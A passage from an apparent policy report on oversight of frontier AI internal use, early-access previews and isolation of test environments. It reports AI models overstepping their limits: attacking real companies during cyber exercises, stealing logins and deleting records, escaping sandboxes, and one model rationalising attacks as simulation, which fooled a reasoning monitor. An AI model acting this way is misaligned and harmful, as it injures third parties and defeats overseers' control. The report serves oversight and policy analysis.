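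The Code of Practice covers part of the gap. Companies that sign it agree to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and to assess its risks over its whole life. Pistillo warns that this doesn't prove the Act covers internal deployment, because the commitments apply to models the Act already covers. A company that releases a model will have to account for its earlier internal use, but one that never releases the model may not have to account for anything.

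### California names internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the problem because its duties expressly cover developers' "internal use" of their frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit and reports of critical safety failures within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine.

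The California law makes clear that internal use matters, but lets the company decide which safeguards are good enough. Ziosi adds that the state will still need to address the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

California's law may make it less important whether European rules exempt a developer's internal use. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework to meet both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A company that has to assess internal use for California gains little from a European exemption, except a smaller chance of penalties in Europe.

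The UK government's AI Security Institute noted in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work out best practice with the industry and is not seeking to impose requirements.

### OpenAI's reviews

In November 2026, OpenAI set out its own rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before it enters the next one. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, summarises the rules in detail.

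| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train, test and use it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | The model's own training to behave well, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and businesses use it | The model's training, filters and investigation of misuse |

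In the middle stage, a model gets access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before giving this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow its actions. It also replays records of staff's real coding work to see how the model behaves. Afterwards, OpenAI monitors all of the model's activity, and staff using its coding agent must normally also run a tool that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

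The move out of isolation is a much better marker of deployment than labels like "research" or "preview" because it happens on a particular day and appears in the company's access records. However, staff also use models during research. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and solved it. If a model in isolation can produce a proof, it can also produce training code or data that staff then copy into the company's main systems. The review should therefore apply when a model's work leaves isolation, even if the model stays there.

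OpenAI also makes these decisions internally. The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. At the lower "High" level, the safeguards have to be ready by deployment. OpenAI publishes test results for its most advanced models when it releases them, so outsiders may not see comparable results for a model it doesn't release.

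OpenAI may add a check even before internal use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on.

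### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. The essay is dated 30 November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

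Critics think the 14-day wait is much too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits come to 84 days, but the actual delay would be smaller because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, researchers would do in 14 days with the old one what they could do in about 11 with the new one, so each wait would delay research by about three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes the essay as a step in the right direction but calls for AI research to be paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

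The small loss of progress is also a reason to wait, if the purpose is to find problems. Two weeks of testing before thousands of engineers rely on a model is worth losing three days' progress. Whether two weeks is enough depends on what the testers look for. If a fault appears only when a model works alone for a week, they have two chances to see it.

The wording is a bigger problem because the wait covers only research meant to improve capabilities. Staff may use the new model for product code, legal work or safety research from the first day. Much AI research could also fit more than one category. A faster way to run experiments, for example, helps safety and capabilities teams equally, and Anthropic decides which kind of research it counts as. The FDA has the same difficulty with research-use-only kits.

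annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a rule that would be easier to check. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days after that, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The law would start with 10 days and could raise this to 90. An auditor could allow early use of one version in an emergency, for example to stop a harmful model that is already doing damage.

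Under this proposal, the developer could continue training during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Staff could be using an old version that has finished its wait while a much stronger one is being tested. This seems acceptable, since the purpose is to keep people from relying on untested versions.

Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this "speed limit" among the five legislative proposals in Amodei's essay, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of even the 60 days proposed, presumably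 because a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone outside the company has to be able to check whether it follows rules like these. Amodei conceded in the September essay that Anthropic's own risk reports could not provide this check because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before release, so they learn little about how staff have used it for the previous six months. Companies have therefore begun to let evaluators work inside them.

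In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly.

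In November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal deployment. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

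Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that they cannot read the company's Slack messages. Apollo Research's team can freely discuss its work only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise.

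These limits matter because evaluators can only assess what they know about. Duke, for example, withheld a critical report from the outside reviewers of its cancer tests. An evaluator who can read ordinary staff messages has some chance of noticing that a document is missing. OpenAI has at least agreed that Apollo Research may publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

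The short length of the pilots is another weakness, because a six-week visit may miss the next model altogether. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British AI policy institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. It says evaluators should cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that this work may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight when deciding what to do next.

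### How far the hospital comparison goes

A hospital that builds its own sepsis tool is both maker and user, as is an AI company that uses its own model. The European rules for in-house devices allow people to rely on the hospital's tool if the hospital meets certain conditions. Three of these would suit an AI company: keeping records of every version, making a public declaration and reviewing how the tool performs.

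The ban on transferring a device to another organisation works less well for AI. It protects people outside the hospital because a sepsis tool is used on the ward. But a company can keep an AI model in-house while releasing the code it writes and the models it helps to train to millions of users. EU regulators already let a hospital send out test results without losing the exemption. If they applied that reasoning to AI, a company could stay exempt while releasing almost everything its model produced.

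A developer's own use involves no patient, so no doctor calls to query an odd result. If an unreleased model writes training code with a hidden flaw, the people the flaw eventually affects won't know that the model wrote the code. The engineers who use the model are best placed to notice a problem, but they also want to finish their work and may have come to trust the model.

AI companies also move much faster. In the three months of the hospital's silent trial, an AI company may have used its model to build much of the next one. The company could still run a two-week silent trial, in which the model proposes changes to the company's software, nobody uses them, and reviewers check a sample. If they checked 200 and found no serious flaw, the true rate of seriously flawed changes could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, or 750 of the 50,000 changes that engineers accept each month.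 The trial would catch a model that is often wrong, but to find rare flaws the company would have to keep checking samples after staff began to use the model.

An AI company could publish something like the hospital's declaration on the day staff first use a model's work outside a test. The declaration could state which systems the model can change and whether it is helping to build another model. Competitors would learn little that they don't already assume. A regulator would have a dated record that the model was in use, even if the company never released the model.

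## Giving outsiders access to a model before release

AI developers also let outsiders use models they do not yet call finished. Some outsiders want to examine a model. In 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated cyberattacks, and the model was the first to complete both. Others want to use a model for their own tasks, as the first users of ChatGPT did in 2022.

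The easiest way to tell access for testing from access for use is to check where the model's output goes. A tester scores the answers, discards them and shares only a report about the model, while a user sends the letter or ships the code. Sometimes the same people do both. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. Those fixes went into a browser that the public uses, so this was consequential use as well as a test. A promise to use a model "for testing only" is worth little more than the certificates that makers of research kits collect from customers, unless someone checks where the output goes.

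Developers choose their own labels for early access, and the words have no fixed meaning.

| Label | What the maker offers | What the maker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator access | A chance to test the model and report on it | Complete freedom to publish, since the company can usually ask for redactions |
| "Research preview" (ChatGPT, 2022) | Free use by anyone, in return for feedback | Any assurance that the answers are correct |
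| "Experimental" (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | Use of the company's newest model | The full technical report |
| "Beta" (Tesla's Full Self-Driving, 2023) | Automated steering, braking and acceleration on city streets | Responsibility for the driving, which stays with the driver |
| "Gated research preview" (Mythos Preview, 2026) | Paid use by selected organisations for security work | General release |

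### ChatGPT in a federal court

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". The first limitation listed in the launch post was that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. OpenAI said this was hard to fix because the training process had no source of truth to check answers against.

Three months after ChatGPT's release, cases it had invented appeared in a court filing. *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel's order of 22 June 2023, describes how they got there. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and relatives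 and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported his client, and it made up six.

Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023, after checking little more than the style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and he sent in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz and LoDuca did not admit what had happened until 25 May. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

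Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith because Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet, and LoDuca had not read any of them. On this reasoning, the person who relies on a tool has to check it, whatever its maker calls it. That works reasonably well for a lawyer, who can look up a case in a few minutes, but it would work much less well for the client, who has to trust the lawyer.

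Schwartz came to rely on the preview for much the same reason that a laboratory builds a test from a research kit when no cleared test exists. His usual tool did not cover his question, and the preview was free.

OpenAI's warning was in a launch post, which people who hear about a product from relatives may never read. ChatGPT's answers also contradicted the warning. When Schwartz asked whether one of the cases was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the two main legal databases. He gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked this and what he made of the answer, so it may not have misled him as much as he first suggested. But most people would find a direct answer to their own question more convincing than a general warning they had read earlier.

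OpenAI had also asked for feedback on harmful answers that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". People can give that feedback only by using the chatbot for real purposes. The label correctly described ChatGPT as unfinished but didn't indicate which uses to avoid.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, it soon led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models. A high ranking attracts users, but it shows that people liked the answers and doesn't show that anyone depended on them.

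Google had not yet published a model card, a developer's description of a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose this sort of information about its models. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer Google had first given a week earlier.

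Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. Google said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Fortune reported that one AI governance expert called the card's information about safety tests "meager", and that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". That summer, British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", and in August Google told Fortune (2025) that AISI and other outside testers had examined the model.

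Google's defence was that it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Google decides when a model has passed that stage, so it also decides when its promise applies, and anyone could use the model in the meantime.

Google's testing of the model matters because testing can protect users even if nobody publishes the results. But users need to see the results to judge whether a model is fit for a particular job. Since the tests were finished, a short summary on the day of release should have taken Google very little work.

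Google also changed what its labels meant. In May, it added a footnote to a new version of the card explaining that the model previously called "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" would refer to a newer version, dated 6 May. A company that had tested the March model could not assume that its results applied to the May model, though both had at some point been called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview".

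### Tesla's beta on public roads

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Beta" exposed pedestrians and other drivers to a test they had never agreed to take part in. Only Tesla's customers had to acknowledge, before first using the software, that they must supervise it constantly and take over when necessary.

In January 2023 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla to file a recall because of concerns about how its driving software behaved in four situations, such as driving through an intersection when the light had been yellow for some time, or going straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla agreed on 7 February, though it did not accept the agency's analysis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which Tesla filed, covers 362,758 cars that had the software or were waiting to install it.

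Tesla wrote that the manoeuvres could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene. The regulator said more bluntly, in an announcement quoted by Fortune (2023), that the software "may cause crashes". Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related, and of no injuries or deaths. A driver who grabs the wheel in time has no reason to make a warranty claim, so although 18 is very few for that many cars, the number is a poor measure of how often the software went wrong.

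Calling the software "beta" did not protect Tesla from a recall, because recalls apply to defects in cars on the road, whatever the maker calls the software. The recall was also easy to carry out, because Tesla could identify every affected car from its records and planned to correct the software over the internet within weeks.

The name "Full Self-Driving" was part of the problem because it contradicted the terms of sale, which required the customer to supervise the driving at every moment. FDA treats that kind of contradiction as evidence that a research label is false. The danger is more immediate with a car, because a driver who believes the name may not be watching when the software makes a mistake.

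### Project Glasswing: a preview meant for real work

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The access was openly intended for real security work, not just for trying out the model.

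Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model for defensive work, which TechInformed describes as mainly finding vulnerabilities, testing programs without seeing their source code, securing devices and staging trial attacks on systems. The price was $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens. It called this a "research preview", but that is far more text than a trial would need.

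In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause enormous damage if attackers broke into it, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those admitted, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

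Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. But it did not want to wait, because it expected other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. In April, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that unauthorised people had been using the model through one of Anthropic's outside vendors.

### What Glasswing found and who had to fix it

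In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders cannot check most of them, because the partners repair their own products and rarely announce what was wrong.

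Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By May the scan had found 23,019 suspected flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those the model rated serious. Of these, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down.

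The gap between findings and fixes grew. The security company VulnCheck, which has followed the project critically, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck attributes this to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

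VulnCheck's description of this as a "staggering failure" is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, and that the ledger leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. By the end of November, Anthropic reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the increase since 2 November may reflect the timing of updates to the ledger, which Anthropic makes in large, infrequent batches.

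VulnCheck has a stronger point about who does the checking. Anthropic's newer scanning service passes more of that work to the maintainers who sign up for it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. Curl is a single project, and a report its maintainers reject as a vulnerability may still describe a bug. Even so, six out of 25 is far below the 94.2 per cent of findings that Anthropic's ledger counted as real.

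Anthropic screened the organisations that used the model, but the volunteers who received the findings were not part of the agreement. The partners could assign paid staff to their own repairs. Anthropic's report in May also compared the volunteers with customers who used one of its public models to find flaws in their own code and patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. The outcome depended on whether the people who had to act on the findings had the time and money to do so, which Anthropic did not control by choosing its users carefully. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

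Six months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the preview with a permanent arrangement. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams, while the models the company sells to everyone block most cybersecurity work. Glasswing's members moved to the level called "Specialized Access", according to the October update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The vetted teams accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) explains.

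### The case for early access

Some faults appear only when many people use a tool for their own purposes, so a developer that waits until it has found them all will never release anything. OpenAI releases a model, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In the launch post for ChatGPT, it said that lessons from earlier releases had helped it reduce harmful and untruthful answers.

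This argument applies only to faults that the developer doesn't know about, and OpenAI's launch post had already described the one that misled Schwartz. The court case taught OpenAI little about its model, though lawyers learned a good deal from it. If a developer already knows about a serious fault, giving more people access mainly increases the number who run into it. Those people may still be better off with the tool, but the developer has to justify the release by the tool's usefulness, not as research.

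Anthropic had a different and stronger case for Glasswing. If attackers were going to have similar models within a year, every month of delay would have left fewer months for repairs. This argument holds only if the people given access will use the time well, so the slow repairs to open-source software matter a lot.

### Choosing the terms

An open preview reaches people a developer would never think to invite, and it uncovers more kinds of fault. A selected group is easier to warn, supervise and cut off, but selection tends to favour large organisations. By June, Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. When a model could do serious damage in the wrong hands, restricting access for a while is still justified. With an ordinary chatbot, developers have less reason to keep people out and more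 reason to tell them plainly what it can't do.

**Permitted uses.** Developers usually find it easier to write "not for production use" than to list what people may do, but such a ban has little force if the developer can see customers ignoring it. Suppose a cloud company offers a preview model on those terms. One customer sends 3,000 requests over two afternoons and then stops. Another has sent about 40,000 every weekday for four months, with a dip at lunchtime. The second customer is almost certainly running a live service, and the company can tell this from its billing records without reading any messages. If it keeps taking the money, it has in effect agreed to that use.

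A list of permitted uses is easier to enforce but can rule out good ones. In the first weeks of Glasswing, the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. That use doesn't fit neatly into the tasks announced at the launch, but few people would want the bank to have refrained. The developer could let users add a purpose by notifying it in a sentence or two. These notices would also show the developer how use of the model was drifting from the list.

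Because a preview changes quickly and a long report would be out of date within weeks, its documentation should be short rather than delayed. Anthropic published full safety testing results for Mythos Preview although only about 50 organisations could use it at first, so a developer can document a preview. A page or two for each version would be enough, as long as it gives the version's date, the tests the developer ran, the known faults and the uses the developer advises against. The date matters because the name may change, as Google's did. The advice about uses should also appear where people type their questions, the only place every user sees.

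Logs of how outsiders use a preview let a developer find the people affected by a fault and notice misuse, but they can be dangerous to keep. A Glasswing partner's logs would describe flaws it has not yet repaired, which an attacker could use, and a lawyer's logs would contain clients' secrets. For most previews, it should be enough to record who used which version, when and how much, and to keep the content of sessions only briefly. More detailed monitoring makes sense where the developer has removed safety filters for a vetted user.

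OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a feedback form and a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Such a form works only if users notice a fault and want to report it. In *Mata*, Schwartz had used ChatGPT and had good reason to keep quiet, and Avianca's lawyers were the first to tell the court that they couldn't find the cases. Incident reporting should therefore be open to people who only receive the output, such as an opposing lawyer, another driver or a volunteer who maintains open-source code.

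When a developer gives outsiders access, someone has to read their reports. Some software maintainers have already received more poor AI-written bug reports than they could deal with. A developer that can't read reports from a million users could admit fewer users.

Without an end date, a preview can last as long as the developer finds the label convenient. A developer could adopt the EU AI Act's limit for real-world tests, which is six months with one possible extension. When the time runs out, it would either publish the full documentation and accept responsibility for a finished product, or close the preview.

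Closing a preview can hurt people who have come to depend on it, as FDA found with laboratory tests, but the problem is much smaller after six months than after fifty years, particularly if everyone knew the date from the start. A developer can also tie the deadline to the number of users, for instance by promising the full documentation after six months or 100,000 users, whichever comes first. A preview that becomes popular in its first week would reach that limit in days, so the developer would need to have the documents nearly finished before opening it.

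## Keeping test environments apart from real systems

Some non-production labels describe environments rather than products. When engineers call an account, a network or a simulated company "test", they are telling colleagues that nothing done there can affect real systems, so it needs less protection and monitoring. If it is connected to real systems anyway, what happens there can harm people who never used the tool or heard of it.

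### Microsoft's old test account

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group backed by the Russian state, had got into its corporate email in late November 2023 through an old account set up for testing. The hackers used the account's permissions to open the mailboxes of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal teams, and copied some emails and attachments. Microsoft detected them on 12 January. It later found that they had also reached source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*.

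Microsoft (2024) acknowledged in a follow-up that the test account did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked why it didn't, and how a test account could have access to executives' email.

Schneier's second question matters more. An extra login step might well have kept these hackers out, but an old test account would still have had access to executives' mail, which another intruder or a careless employee could have misused. Although the account was created for testing, its permissions determined what a hacker could do with it. An organisation can check for this problem by logging in to each of its test accounts and seeing which real systems it can open. It should start with the accounts that no current employee is responsible for.

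### Anthropic's four incidents

In some AI tests, the developer also tells the model that it is in a test. In a "capture the flag" exercise, testers ask a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which the computers turned out to belong to real companies. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident with the same cause.

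| Model | What it did | What outsiders suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon the task, had no way to, and carried on | Break-ins at third parties |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Stolen login details, bulk copying of user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used a security company's login details to enter its database |
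| Internal research model | Looked for other targets when it could not reach the intended one | A break-in at one company, which ended when the model concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own two days earlier. It found three of the four incidents within a day and wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The review had missed some runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among them in August while collecting records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic found no other case as serious in a much wider search of about 481 million records.

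The fourth incident dated from January and the earliest of the others from April. Break-ins at real companies therefore went undetected for months, although a search could find most of them in a day. Occasional spot checks would not have helped much. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review had done damage, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. Monitoring the network is a better check, because a test with no internet access should produce no outside traffic and a single connection is enough to raise the alarm. The runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left plenty of time to stop them.

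### The same mistake at OpenAI and Meta

On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that tests of OpenAI's models had the same kind of fault. Those models had also been told that they had no internet access, and one of them broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Neither developer had caught the mistake in its partner's exercises, much as each of Duke's committees had trusted someone else to check the science.

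Meta followed on 5 August, and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted its case as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Meta said its model had exploited a weakness in "a third-party service", according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta's model had also got online through an evaluation partner's error.

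In the incident that had prompted Anthropic's review, by contrast, OpenAI had isolated its test environment. Several of its models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. So a test label can be true when staff write it and become false because of what the model does.

Outsiders sometimes learned of these incidents late. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

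### Why "only a simulation" is a dangerous assumption

Staff who believe that a test is sealed off have good reasons to remove other protections. Anthropic ran its models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its largest training runs, and did not apply it to every other run that used tools. Both decisions are defensible if the test can't reach anything outside it, but that shared assumption was wrong, so several protections were missing at once. Patients can similarly be left without several protections when a laboratory builds its own test from a research-use-only kit.

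The assumption can also lead a model to treat breaking into a real company, which is a crime, as the assigned exercise of breaking into a fictional one. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in its models, which had taken their instructions as true. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers showed Mythos 5 individual results from the run without context, it was much more likely to recognise a real system than it had been during the incident. When they replayed the run from various points with stronger hints that the system was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking unless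 the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The research model that stopped on its own is less reassuring than it first appeared, because it kept attacking in most of the attempts when Anthropic replayed its run.

Even an unbiased model would cause trouble if it acted on its best guess about whether a target is real. Suppose a model is 99 per cent sure that its target is simulated, and its confidence is accurate. Over 1,000 such exercises, it would attack about ten real organisations. An attack made by mistake can destroy a company's records, while stopping by mistake spoils only one exercise, so a model should not attack just because its target is probably simulated.

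The claim that nothing real is at stake can mislead monitors too. Anthropic tested whether newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted this claim in the model's reasoning. The systems that can block an action as it happens caught these behaviours reliably.

Too much caution would also cause problems. Good exercises contain realistic details, so a model that stopped whenever something seemed real would score badly on them. The developer could then underestimate how dangerous the model was and release it with weak safeguards. So the model should not have to guess which systems it may attack. None of the four exercises specified this, and Anthropic thinks a clear list might have prevented some of the harm. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues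 that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and with a model like that, the network has to block access to everything not on the list. The early Opus 4.6 also needed a way to give up and tell someone, which its testers could have provided with little effort.

### OpenAI's September pause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety. Under its new rules, staff who receive an alert about a serious breach have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the work if they can't.

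A month later an agent in training got out again. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, summarises OpenAI's report on the incident of 20 September. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

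Under OpenAI's own rule, the run should have ended within half an hour of the alert. Detection had worked well, but the next step, which should have been easier, failed. The harm to outsiders seems to have been slight, since the agent was asking a chatbot questions and not attacking anyone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

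OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

### Checking the new safeguards

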